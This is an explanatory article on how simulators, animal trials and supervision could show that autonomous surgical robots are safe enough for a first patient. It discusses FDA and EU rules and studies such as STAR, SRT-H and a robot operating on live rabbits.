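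To replace the trial, the company would need to validate the simulator against measurements from living animals, which would save animals only if the company could reuse that validation for later policies or products. Even then, a new policy might pull the tissue in a direction that no earlier policy had tried and for which nobody had checked the simulator. Some simulators could not qualify no matter how much data the company collected. For example, the company could not use the one from Seoul to answer the second question because it does not model tearing.

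At the webinar, someone asked whether a manufacturer could use simulation alone to support a device in the FDA's highest risk class. Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team there, replied that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", because model influence and decision consequence would both be near their maximum. He thought combining real clinical data with simulated patients would be easier.

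### How autonomous are the robots on sale?

Most surgical robots on the market have not needed this kind of evidence about a learned policy, because a surgeon controls their movements. Researchers commonly use a scale that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The robot only carries out the surgeon's movements |
| 1: Robot assistance | The surgeon stays in continuous control while the robot guides or steadies the instruments |
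| 2: Task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task, such as placing a row of stitches, and the robot performs it |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, and the surgeon chooses or approves it |
| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a surgeon's supervision |
| 5: Full autonomy | The robot performs a whole operation without a surgeon |

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots among FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023 and rated them on a similar scale that starts at level 1. They placed 86% at level 1, 6% at level 3, and none above level 3.

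The evidence needed from simulation depends on the robot's level of autonomy. At levels 0 and 1, engineers mainly need to show that the instruments move accurately and stop safely. From level 2 upwards, the robot decides at least some of its own movements, so the evidence also has to cover how the policy behaves in anatomy it has not encountered before. The retractor arm would probably count as level 2.

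The FDA decides how to review a device based on its risk and intended use, not on this scale. Most surgical robots have reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is difficult for a robot that operates on soft tissue by itself if no earlier device does the same. The manufacturer would then need the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, or full premarket approval, for the highest risk class.

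### When the software changes after clearance

A manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a policy that moves instruments inside a patient would usually be such a change, so even if retraining takes only a night, the developer may need a new clearance before installing the new version in hospitals.

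Since 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and how the changes could affect risk. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the network that finds a surgical clip in the camera image, provided the new version does no worse on a fixed set of real recordings. It would not normally allow the manufacturer to add a different surgical operation, because that would change the intended use.

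A manufacturer could use simulation to test each new version on thousands of cases that the old version handled correctly. But it would then rely on the simulator again for every update, with less real-world testing each time. A policy trained in the simulator could also learn to exploit a flaw that the old version never used. The plan would therefore need some new real-world tests and a limit on how far the policy may change before the manufacturer has to validate the simulator again.

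### European rules for surgical robots

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, the manufacturer of a surgical robot needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The regulation allows manufacturers to take account of "biophysical or modelling research" when they choose materials and physical properties, but only if the validity of that research has already been demonstrated. It also requires a clinical evaluation of the device, and simulated results do not count as clinical data for that evaluation.

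The EU's AI Act also requires devices that use AI and need assessment by a notified body to have training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and settings the device is for. A manufacturer that trained a policy on simulated tissue would therefore have to show that the tissue represents real patients, even if it did not use simulated results as evidence of safety. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance do not count as a substantial modification, which resembles the US approach to software updates.

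In July 2026 the EU postponed these AI requirements for regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For cars, the AI Act leaves most of the requirements to vehicle-approval law such as Regulation 2022/1426.

### What each regime wants from the real world

| | Driverless cars under UN and EU rules | Surgical robots under FDA rules |
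|---|---|---|
| What simulation can support | That the car copes with many variations of a situation, as part of a safety case | An answer to one narrow question |
| How the developer justifies the simulator | Comparison with physical tests, within a documented scope | Verification and validation in proportion to the model risk |
| Learned simulators | No separate rules; a UN group plans a reference document on AI for June 2027 | Outside the 2023 guidance |
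| Real evidence before release | Track and road tests | Bench tests, and animal or clinical data where the claim needs them |
| Real evidence after release | Continuous monitoring and reporting | Reports of injuries and malfunctions, and sometimes further studies |

Car and medical device regulators both judge a simulator by what it is used for, and ask for more evidence when a wrong result would hurt people. Neither group sets a general figure for how accurate a simulator has to be. For cars, the assessor and the manufacturer argue over the safety case. For medical devices, the manufacturer has to justify its goals to the FDA. The FDA's panel at the webinar described the final judgement as partly subjective.

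The larger difference is that regulators can leave more of the evidence until after release for robotaxis than for surgical robots. A robotaxi fleet covers enough miles for monitoring to uncover many errors that the simulator missed. An autonomous surgical robot would begin with a handful of operations, and each error could injure a patient. Monitoring would take far longer to reveal an uncommon fault, so more of the real-world evidence has to come from tests on tissue and animals before the robot operates on its first patient.

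## When is a surgical robot safe enough to try on a patient?

Researchers usually test a surgical robot in a simulator, on a phantom, on tissue outside the body and in live animals before anyone considers using it on a patient. Each stage adds causes of failure that were missing from the earlier ones.

| Stage | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Thousands of attempts, including deliberate faults, without harm | Whatever the program leaves out |
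| Phantom | A real robot, real cameras and real lighting | Real tissue |
| *Ex vivo* tissue | Real texture, and anatomy that varies between animals | Blood flow, breathing, and everything that happens after the operation |
| Live animal | Bleeding, movement, smoke from electrosurgery, and recovery | Human anatomy and usually disease |
| Supervised first use in people | Human anatomy, inflammation, scars and other illnesses | Enough cases to measure uncommon harms |

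*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an article on autonomous surgery, explains why a living body is much harder to operate on than removed tissue. Organs move with breathing and gut contractions, anatomy differs from patient to patient, and different organs can have similar textures. Some harms also take time to appear. A join between two pieces of bowel can look sound at the end of an operation and leak days later, which a test on removed tissue can't reveal.

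### STAR's bowel surgery in live pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was tested in live animals before most learned systems existed. In 2022 it joined sections of intestine in pigs through keyhole incisions. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the study used four animals and that the robot placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. It still needed frequent corrections. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed about 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals.

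STAR followed a plan that a human had approved. Its software combined a planner with hand-written rules for moving from one stage to the next, and an enhanced endoscope tracked near-infrared markers on the tissue. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, who led the project, later compared the work to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route (The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025)).

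### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

Krieger's group then replaced the fixed plan with two neural networks. The resulting system completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on all eight of the pig gallbladders it was tested on, outside the body (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SRT-H*).

SRT-H learned from people operating a da Vinci robot, and its developers describe no training in simulation. The *SRT-H* (2025) project page reports about 18,000 short demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that matches this description, contains about 20 hours of recordings. The recordings included both video and the movements of both arms, which gave the networks actions to imitate, although news reports often say that the robot learned by watching videos.

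The system works in a cycle:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level network receives the five most recent pictures from the endoscope.
2. It outputs the next surgical step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also outputs a flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right.
3. The low-level network receives either the step or the correction, depending on the flag.
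4. It combines this instruction with the camera images and produces about two seconds of movement.

To teach the corrections, people deliberately put the robot into bad positions, for instance by missing a grasp, and then demonstrated the recovery. In one trial, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes when the high-level network redirected it to one. In others, the robot overshot the tube or failed to grasp the gallbladder, then recovered.

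The recoveries matter because the stage has 17 steps. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the high-level network predicted the next step with 97% accuracy, the need for a correction with 95%, and the right correction with 70%. If each step had depended on a single prediction with 97% accuracy, only about 60% of operations would have gone through without a wrong instruction. SRT-H makes a new prediction every three seconds, so it can often replace a wrong instruction before the instrument has done anything permanent, but it cannot undo a cut.

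Kim and colleagues describe the trials as fully autonomous, although the robot paused while people loaded new clips or swapped the clip applier for the scissors, as a surgical nurse would.

In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance than an expert surgeon, but took nearly 41% longer. The researchers had modified the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue afterwards. The comparison therefore measured movement and time, but couldn't show whether the robot or the surgeon placed more secure clips or damaged less tissue.

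The researchers also added red dye to imitate blood, which was not in the networks' training data, and the robot still performed well. The dye changed the colour of the scene, but it didn't well up from a cut vessel and hide the duct as blood can, and the tissue didn't move with breathing. Eight trials without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of almost one in three, so trying the robot on a patient would require much better evidence even if a living gallbladder behaved exactly like a removed one.

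### From a simulator to live rabbits

A Korean group (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has since moved a learned policy from a simulator to live rabbits, where it performed part of an appendix removal, including cutting. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* is the companion study to the tissue simulator from Seoul National University Hospital, and it shows how a simulator can help even when its tissue moves inaccurately.

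The researchers attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments to record how the instruments turned, tilted, slid and closed. They trained policies of 31 designs on 533 recordings from two rabbit cadavers and ran each design 16 times in the simulator. The best design lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed the second instrument on the tissue in 13 of 16 runs. In the other three, the instrument strained more than 10 mm away from its entry point in the abdominal wall, which the researchers counted as a safety violation.

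Developers often compare policies by how closely their outputs match recorded human movements, but doing so here would have led the researchers to choose a worse policy. As they allowed more of the image network to change during training, the match improved steadily, while safety violations in the simulator rose from 6% of runs to 69%.

On a real robot with a rabbit cadaver, the chosen design produced no violations in 15 sessions. The researchers then discarded the trained policy and used the same design to train a new one from scratch on 849 recordings from four live rabbits. They accepted the new policy after checking it against preset limits on recordings that were not used to train it. The simulator therefore helped them choose the design but did not test the policy that eventually operated.

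The simulated task ended when the instrument closed on the tissue, so it could not have tested the cut either. In the training recordings, the surgeon rehearsed the cut repeatedly in each animal with the electric current off and divided the appendix only once, in the last recording. The policy had at most four examples of what living tissue looks like as it burns and separates.

On a single day, the researchers ran the policy on four other live rabbits.

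| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with the current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Starting measurements within the range of the demonstrations | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |

In the fourth rabbit, one arm started close to the limit of its joints. An automatic safeguard stopped it before the policy could move anything, and the surgeons finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation without visible abnormalities. While the policy was in control, the instruments stayed within 0.84 mm of their entry points, and the cutting instrument was closed whenever the current was on, as it should have been.

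The policy controlled only a short part of each operation. A surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to indicate the current phase. The researchers had built a network to recognise the phase from the video, but in the live animals its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about the same as guessing among the four phases.

Completing three of four tasks is consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The three runs under policy control are also too few to rule out a serious injury rate of up to 63%. Yee and colleagues report no disease in the rabbits, but surgeons normally remove a human appendix because it is inflamed, and inflammation changes how the tissue looks and tears.

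### Other work in live animals and people

Researchers have tested several other systems on live animals, including CUHK's VPPV, but most of these systems do less dangerous work than cutting. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) automated the camera while surgeons performed complete kidney removals on live pigs. They report that the automated camera gave a steadier and more informative view than a human assistant did.

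When blood or smoke covered the view and the surgeon paused, Gao and colleagues' recognition software sometimes continued to report an active phase of the operation. A test on a removed organ would not have provoked this mistake. They consider it unlikely to affect the camera work, since nothing critical happens during a pause. But if a robot holding the scissors made the same mistake, it could cut while its view was blocked.

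At a conference in November 2026, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins showed part of a gallbladder operation that he said a robot had performed on a live pig. This goes beyond operating on tissue removed from the body. But a demonstration doesn't give a success rate, which requires counting all the attempts.

Robots have already done some work on patients autonomously. Clubic's *Des robots humanoïdes réalisent une opération chirurgicale avec des outils médicaux standards* mentions a dental robot that operated on a person in the United States in 2024. Teeth are hard and keep their shape, so that success is little evidence that a robot could operate safely on soft tissue. The article is mainly about two humanoid robots that removed a pig's gallbladder, but surgeons controlled every movement remotely, so that operation is not evidence of autonomy. Yee and colleagues believe their rabbit experiments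 were the first in which a learned policy fired electrosurgery in a living body. If they are right, no learned policy had yet done so in a patient.

### Following a plan and choosing an action

Unberath argues that a robot that chooses its own actions needs a different kind of evidence, and Health Data Management quotes him as saying that thinking about safety "changes dramatically" for such a robot. Some existing robots in eye surgery and orthopaedics carry out a precisely specified plan. Engineers can test them largely by measuring how accurately and consistently they follow the plan, while a surgeon is responsible for whether it suits the patient. When a robot decides what to do next, its developers also have to test its decisions across a range of anatomies, situations and operating rooms.

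Suppose 2% of patients have an unusual arrangement of ducts, and the robot always cuts the wrong one in those patients. A trial in 100 randomly chosen patients has a 13% chance of including none of them, and the robot would then finish with a perfect record. Measuring the accuracy of its cuts to a tenth of a millimetre wouldn't reveal the error, because the robot would cut where it aimed but aim at the wrong duct.

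Researchers can test the unusual anatomy on purpose rather than rely on luck to encounter it. A simulator works well for this if the policy's fault is in recognising the anatomy. Researchers can build the rare arrangement, vary the lighting and the amount of fat over the ducts, and find out where the policy goes wrong. They can then reproduce the worst cases in a phantom. An animal trial can't easily do this, because researchers have to work with the anatomy each animal has, and a pig's anatomy differs from a person's.

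Neither SRT-H nor Yee's rabbit policy has met this standard yet. SRT-H was tested on only eight gallbladders, all from pigs. Yee's policy chose the movements but not the phase, and the system failed when software had to choose the phase as well.

### Can a supervising surgeon catch the mistake?

Developers can reduce the burden of proof by keeping a surgeon in charge. If a robot makes a dangerous error in a fraction $e$ of operations, and the surgeon stops a fraction $c$ of those errors in time, the rate of harm is

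$$h = e\,(1-c).$$

A robot that makes a dangerous error in 3% of operations would then harm 0.3% of patients if the surgeon caught nine errors out of ten. That is within the range of surgeons' own injury rates in keyhole gallbladder removal. If the surgeon caught only half of the errors, the robot would need an error rate of 0.6% to harm as few patients. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 3% takes about 100 trials without a dangerous error, and showing that it is below 0.6% takes about 500. So the amount of testing a robot needs before its first patient depends heavily on $c$, and developers can't just assume a value for it.

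The faster a surgical robot moves, the less time a surgeon has to stop an error. In the rabbit study, the controller capped the instruments at 50 mm a second. At that speed, an instrument 5 mm from a blood vessel reaches it in a tenth of a second. A surgeon who needs one second to notice the error and respond would be too late. At 2 mm a second, the surgeon would have 2.5 seconds, but the operation would take much longer. Slowing down only near vessels would be a good compromise if the software could reliably locate them.

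Staying attentive is also difficult for a supervising surgeon. If the robot has a 1% error rate, the surgeon watches about 99 uneventful operations for every one that needs an intervention. As the robot improves, the surgeon gets less practice at intervening, and after years of supervision may also have less recent practice at the operation itself.

Some errors are hard for even an attentive surgeon to see, because the surgeon usually watches the same endoscope picture that the policy receives. If fat makes one duct look like another, both may misidentify it. Suppose half of a robot's dangerous errors are clumsy movements, of which the surgeon catches 90%, and half are misread anatomy, of which the surgeon catches 20%. The surgeon then catches 55% overall. If the robot makes a dangerous error in 1% of operations, the uncaught errors harm 0.45% of patients. Estimating the catch rate from clumsy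 movements alone would give 0.1%.

The rabbit trials couldn't measure $c$, because the surgeon never had to take over from the policy in the middle of a movement. Researchers could measure it without endangering anyone by having surgeons supervise a long series of operations in a simulator or on a phantom, inserting realistic faults without warning, and recording how often and how quickly the surgeons respond. If the surgeons caught all of 60 faults, researchers could be 95% confident that $c$ is above 95%. The test would probably overstate $c$ somewhat, since surgeons who know they are being tested expect something to go wrong. The faults would also have to be rare enough for the surgeons to get bored.

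#### Safeguards that don't depend on reaction time

Having the robot ask the surgeon before an irreversible step, such as cutting a duct, is safer than relying on the surgeon to interrupt it during the step. A missed grasp, by contrast, delays the operation by only a few seconds. SRT-H already stops for people to change its tools, and a pause before each cut would give the surgeon time to check where the scissors are. The pause would add little protection if the surgeon started approving every cut by habit.

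Yee's robot also had automatic checks. The policy could turn on the electric current only if its output passed a set threshold, it had requested current twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaw was closed, the system was armed and an operator had enabled it. In the fourth rabbit, software stopped the arm without a human having to react. Engineers can test such checks thousands of times in a simulator and on the bench, because whether the jaw is closed doesn't depend on the patient's anatomy. For the same reason, the checks can't detect whether the jaw has closed on the right tissue.

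A robot could also hand over control when its confidence is low. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes shared control in which the balance between surgeon and robot shifts with the system's confidence. This works only if the confidence falls when the robot is wrong. In rehearsals on the cadaver, Yee's phase network typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds and stayed there, because the images were unlike its training images. Developers would have to show that a network reports low confidence in such a situation.

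### How good does the robot have to be?

People disagree about thresholds partly because they compare the robot with different things.

One possible standard is the average surgeon. If the average injury rate is 0.3%, a robot with that rate would leave the total number of injuries unchanged. But suppose half of surgeons injure 0.2% of their patients and the other half 0.4%. The robot would lower the risk for patients of the weaker surgeons and raise it for patients of the better ones. Hospitals testing new robots may well have better surgeons than average, so their patients would have the least to gain.

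Another standard is the **patient's best available alternative**. In a region without a surgeon, that may be a long wait or no operation, so even a mediocre robot could be an improvement. In a well-staffed hospital, it may be a surgeon with an excellent record or a simpler device. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reports a critic's response to an earlier version of the STAR robot, which was that staplers can join bowel in seconds. Showing that a robot outperforms surgeons who stitch by hand therefore doesn't show that it is better than a stapler.

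The strictest standard is **near-certainty before first use**. It protects the first patients best, but developers cannot meet it for the whole robot. Showing that the injury rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 injury-free operations under realistic conditions, and only operations on people fully reproduce human disease. Near-certainty is reasonable for the parts that developers can test exhaustively, such as the emergency stop, the speed limit and the checks on the electric current.

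For a first patient, the most defensible comparison is between the robot and the treatment otherwise available, because that is the choice the patient faces. A capable surgeon is always in the room during supervised first use, so the alternative is an operation by that surgeon. The robot under supervision therefore has to be about as safe as the surgeon alone, or the patient is accepting extra risk for the benefit of others.

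#### Does the case for early driverless cars carry over?

The argument for releasing driverless cars before they are nearly perfect is that people will die in crashes during the wait. If cars 10% safer than human drivers had done all the driving on US roads in 2013, about 3,300 fewer people would have died. Waiting ten years for a much better car would give up that reduction in deaths every year, along with the driving experience that helps make later versions safer. The argument depends on the cars being safer at release and on early crashes not turning the public against them.

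The numbers are smaller for surgery. The SRT-H project page puts gallbladder removals in the US at about 700,000 a year. At a bile-duct injury rate of 0.3%, a robot that was 10% safer would prevent about 210 injuries a year if it performed all of these operations. It couldn't come close to that while each robot needed its own supervising surgeon, nor would it relieve a shortage of surgeons, which *ImitateCholec* cites as one reason for the work. The benefits would come once one surgeon could supervise several robots, but the supervision would then be weaker.

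Surgical robots also learn more slowly from use than self-driving cars do. A robotaxi fleet can drive two million miles in a week, while a hospital trying out a robot might record only a few operations. A detailed recording of each operation would still be valuable.

Consent makes some risk easier to justify in surgery than on the road, provided the patient knows how large that risk might be. A patient can refuse the robot and still have the operation, whereas a pedestrian never agrees to share the road with an experimental car. A surgeon could tell the patient how many animals the robot had operated on and how many of those operations had gone well, but couldn't give a reliable injury rate. The patient also has to know that the same surgeon would otherwise do the operation by hand.

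These differences weaken the case for early release. Delay leads to fewer deaths in surgery than on the roads, and the person who takes the risk usually has a good alternative. There is still a case for a small, early trial, because nothing else can show how the robot handles human disease.

### Introducing the robot in stages

A first trial can begin with actions that the surgeon can easily reverse. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* calls controlling the camera and exposing tissue natural entry points for autonomy, because they relieve the surgeon of routine work without replacing surgical judgement. If the camera moves to the wrong place, the surgeon stops operating and moves it back. Holding tissue aside to expose the area is riskier because pulling too hard can tear it, but limiting the force reduces that risk. Clipping could follow,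 with the surgeon approving each clip, and cutting would come last.

Success at one stage is only partial evidence for the next. Good results from a camera robot in 200 patients show that its vision software works with human anatomy, blood and smoke, but not how its instruments would handle a duct.

The first trials include too few patients to measure the injury rate directly. Ten operations without an injury are still consistent with an injury rate of up to 26%. Surgeon takeovers give earlier warning, because the surgeon will probably have to intervene several times for every injury. Suppose the researchers decide in advance to pause the trial if the surgeon has to prevent a serious error in two or more of the first 20 operations. A robot that makes such errors in 2% of operations would trigger the pause only 6% of the time, while one that makes them in 15% would trigger it 82% of the time.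 This assumes that the surgeon notices the errors, so someone else should review the recordings afterwards for any the surgeon missed.

If the developers retrain the policy during the trial, they have to restart the count. Before they use the new version on a patient, they can test it in the simulator and on recordings from the earlier patients, which will provide data on human tissue that no earlier stage could supply. Follow-up has to last long enough to catch leaks, infections and scarring. For some patients that means months, whereas the researchers watched the rabbits for a week.
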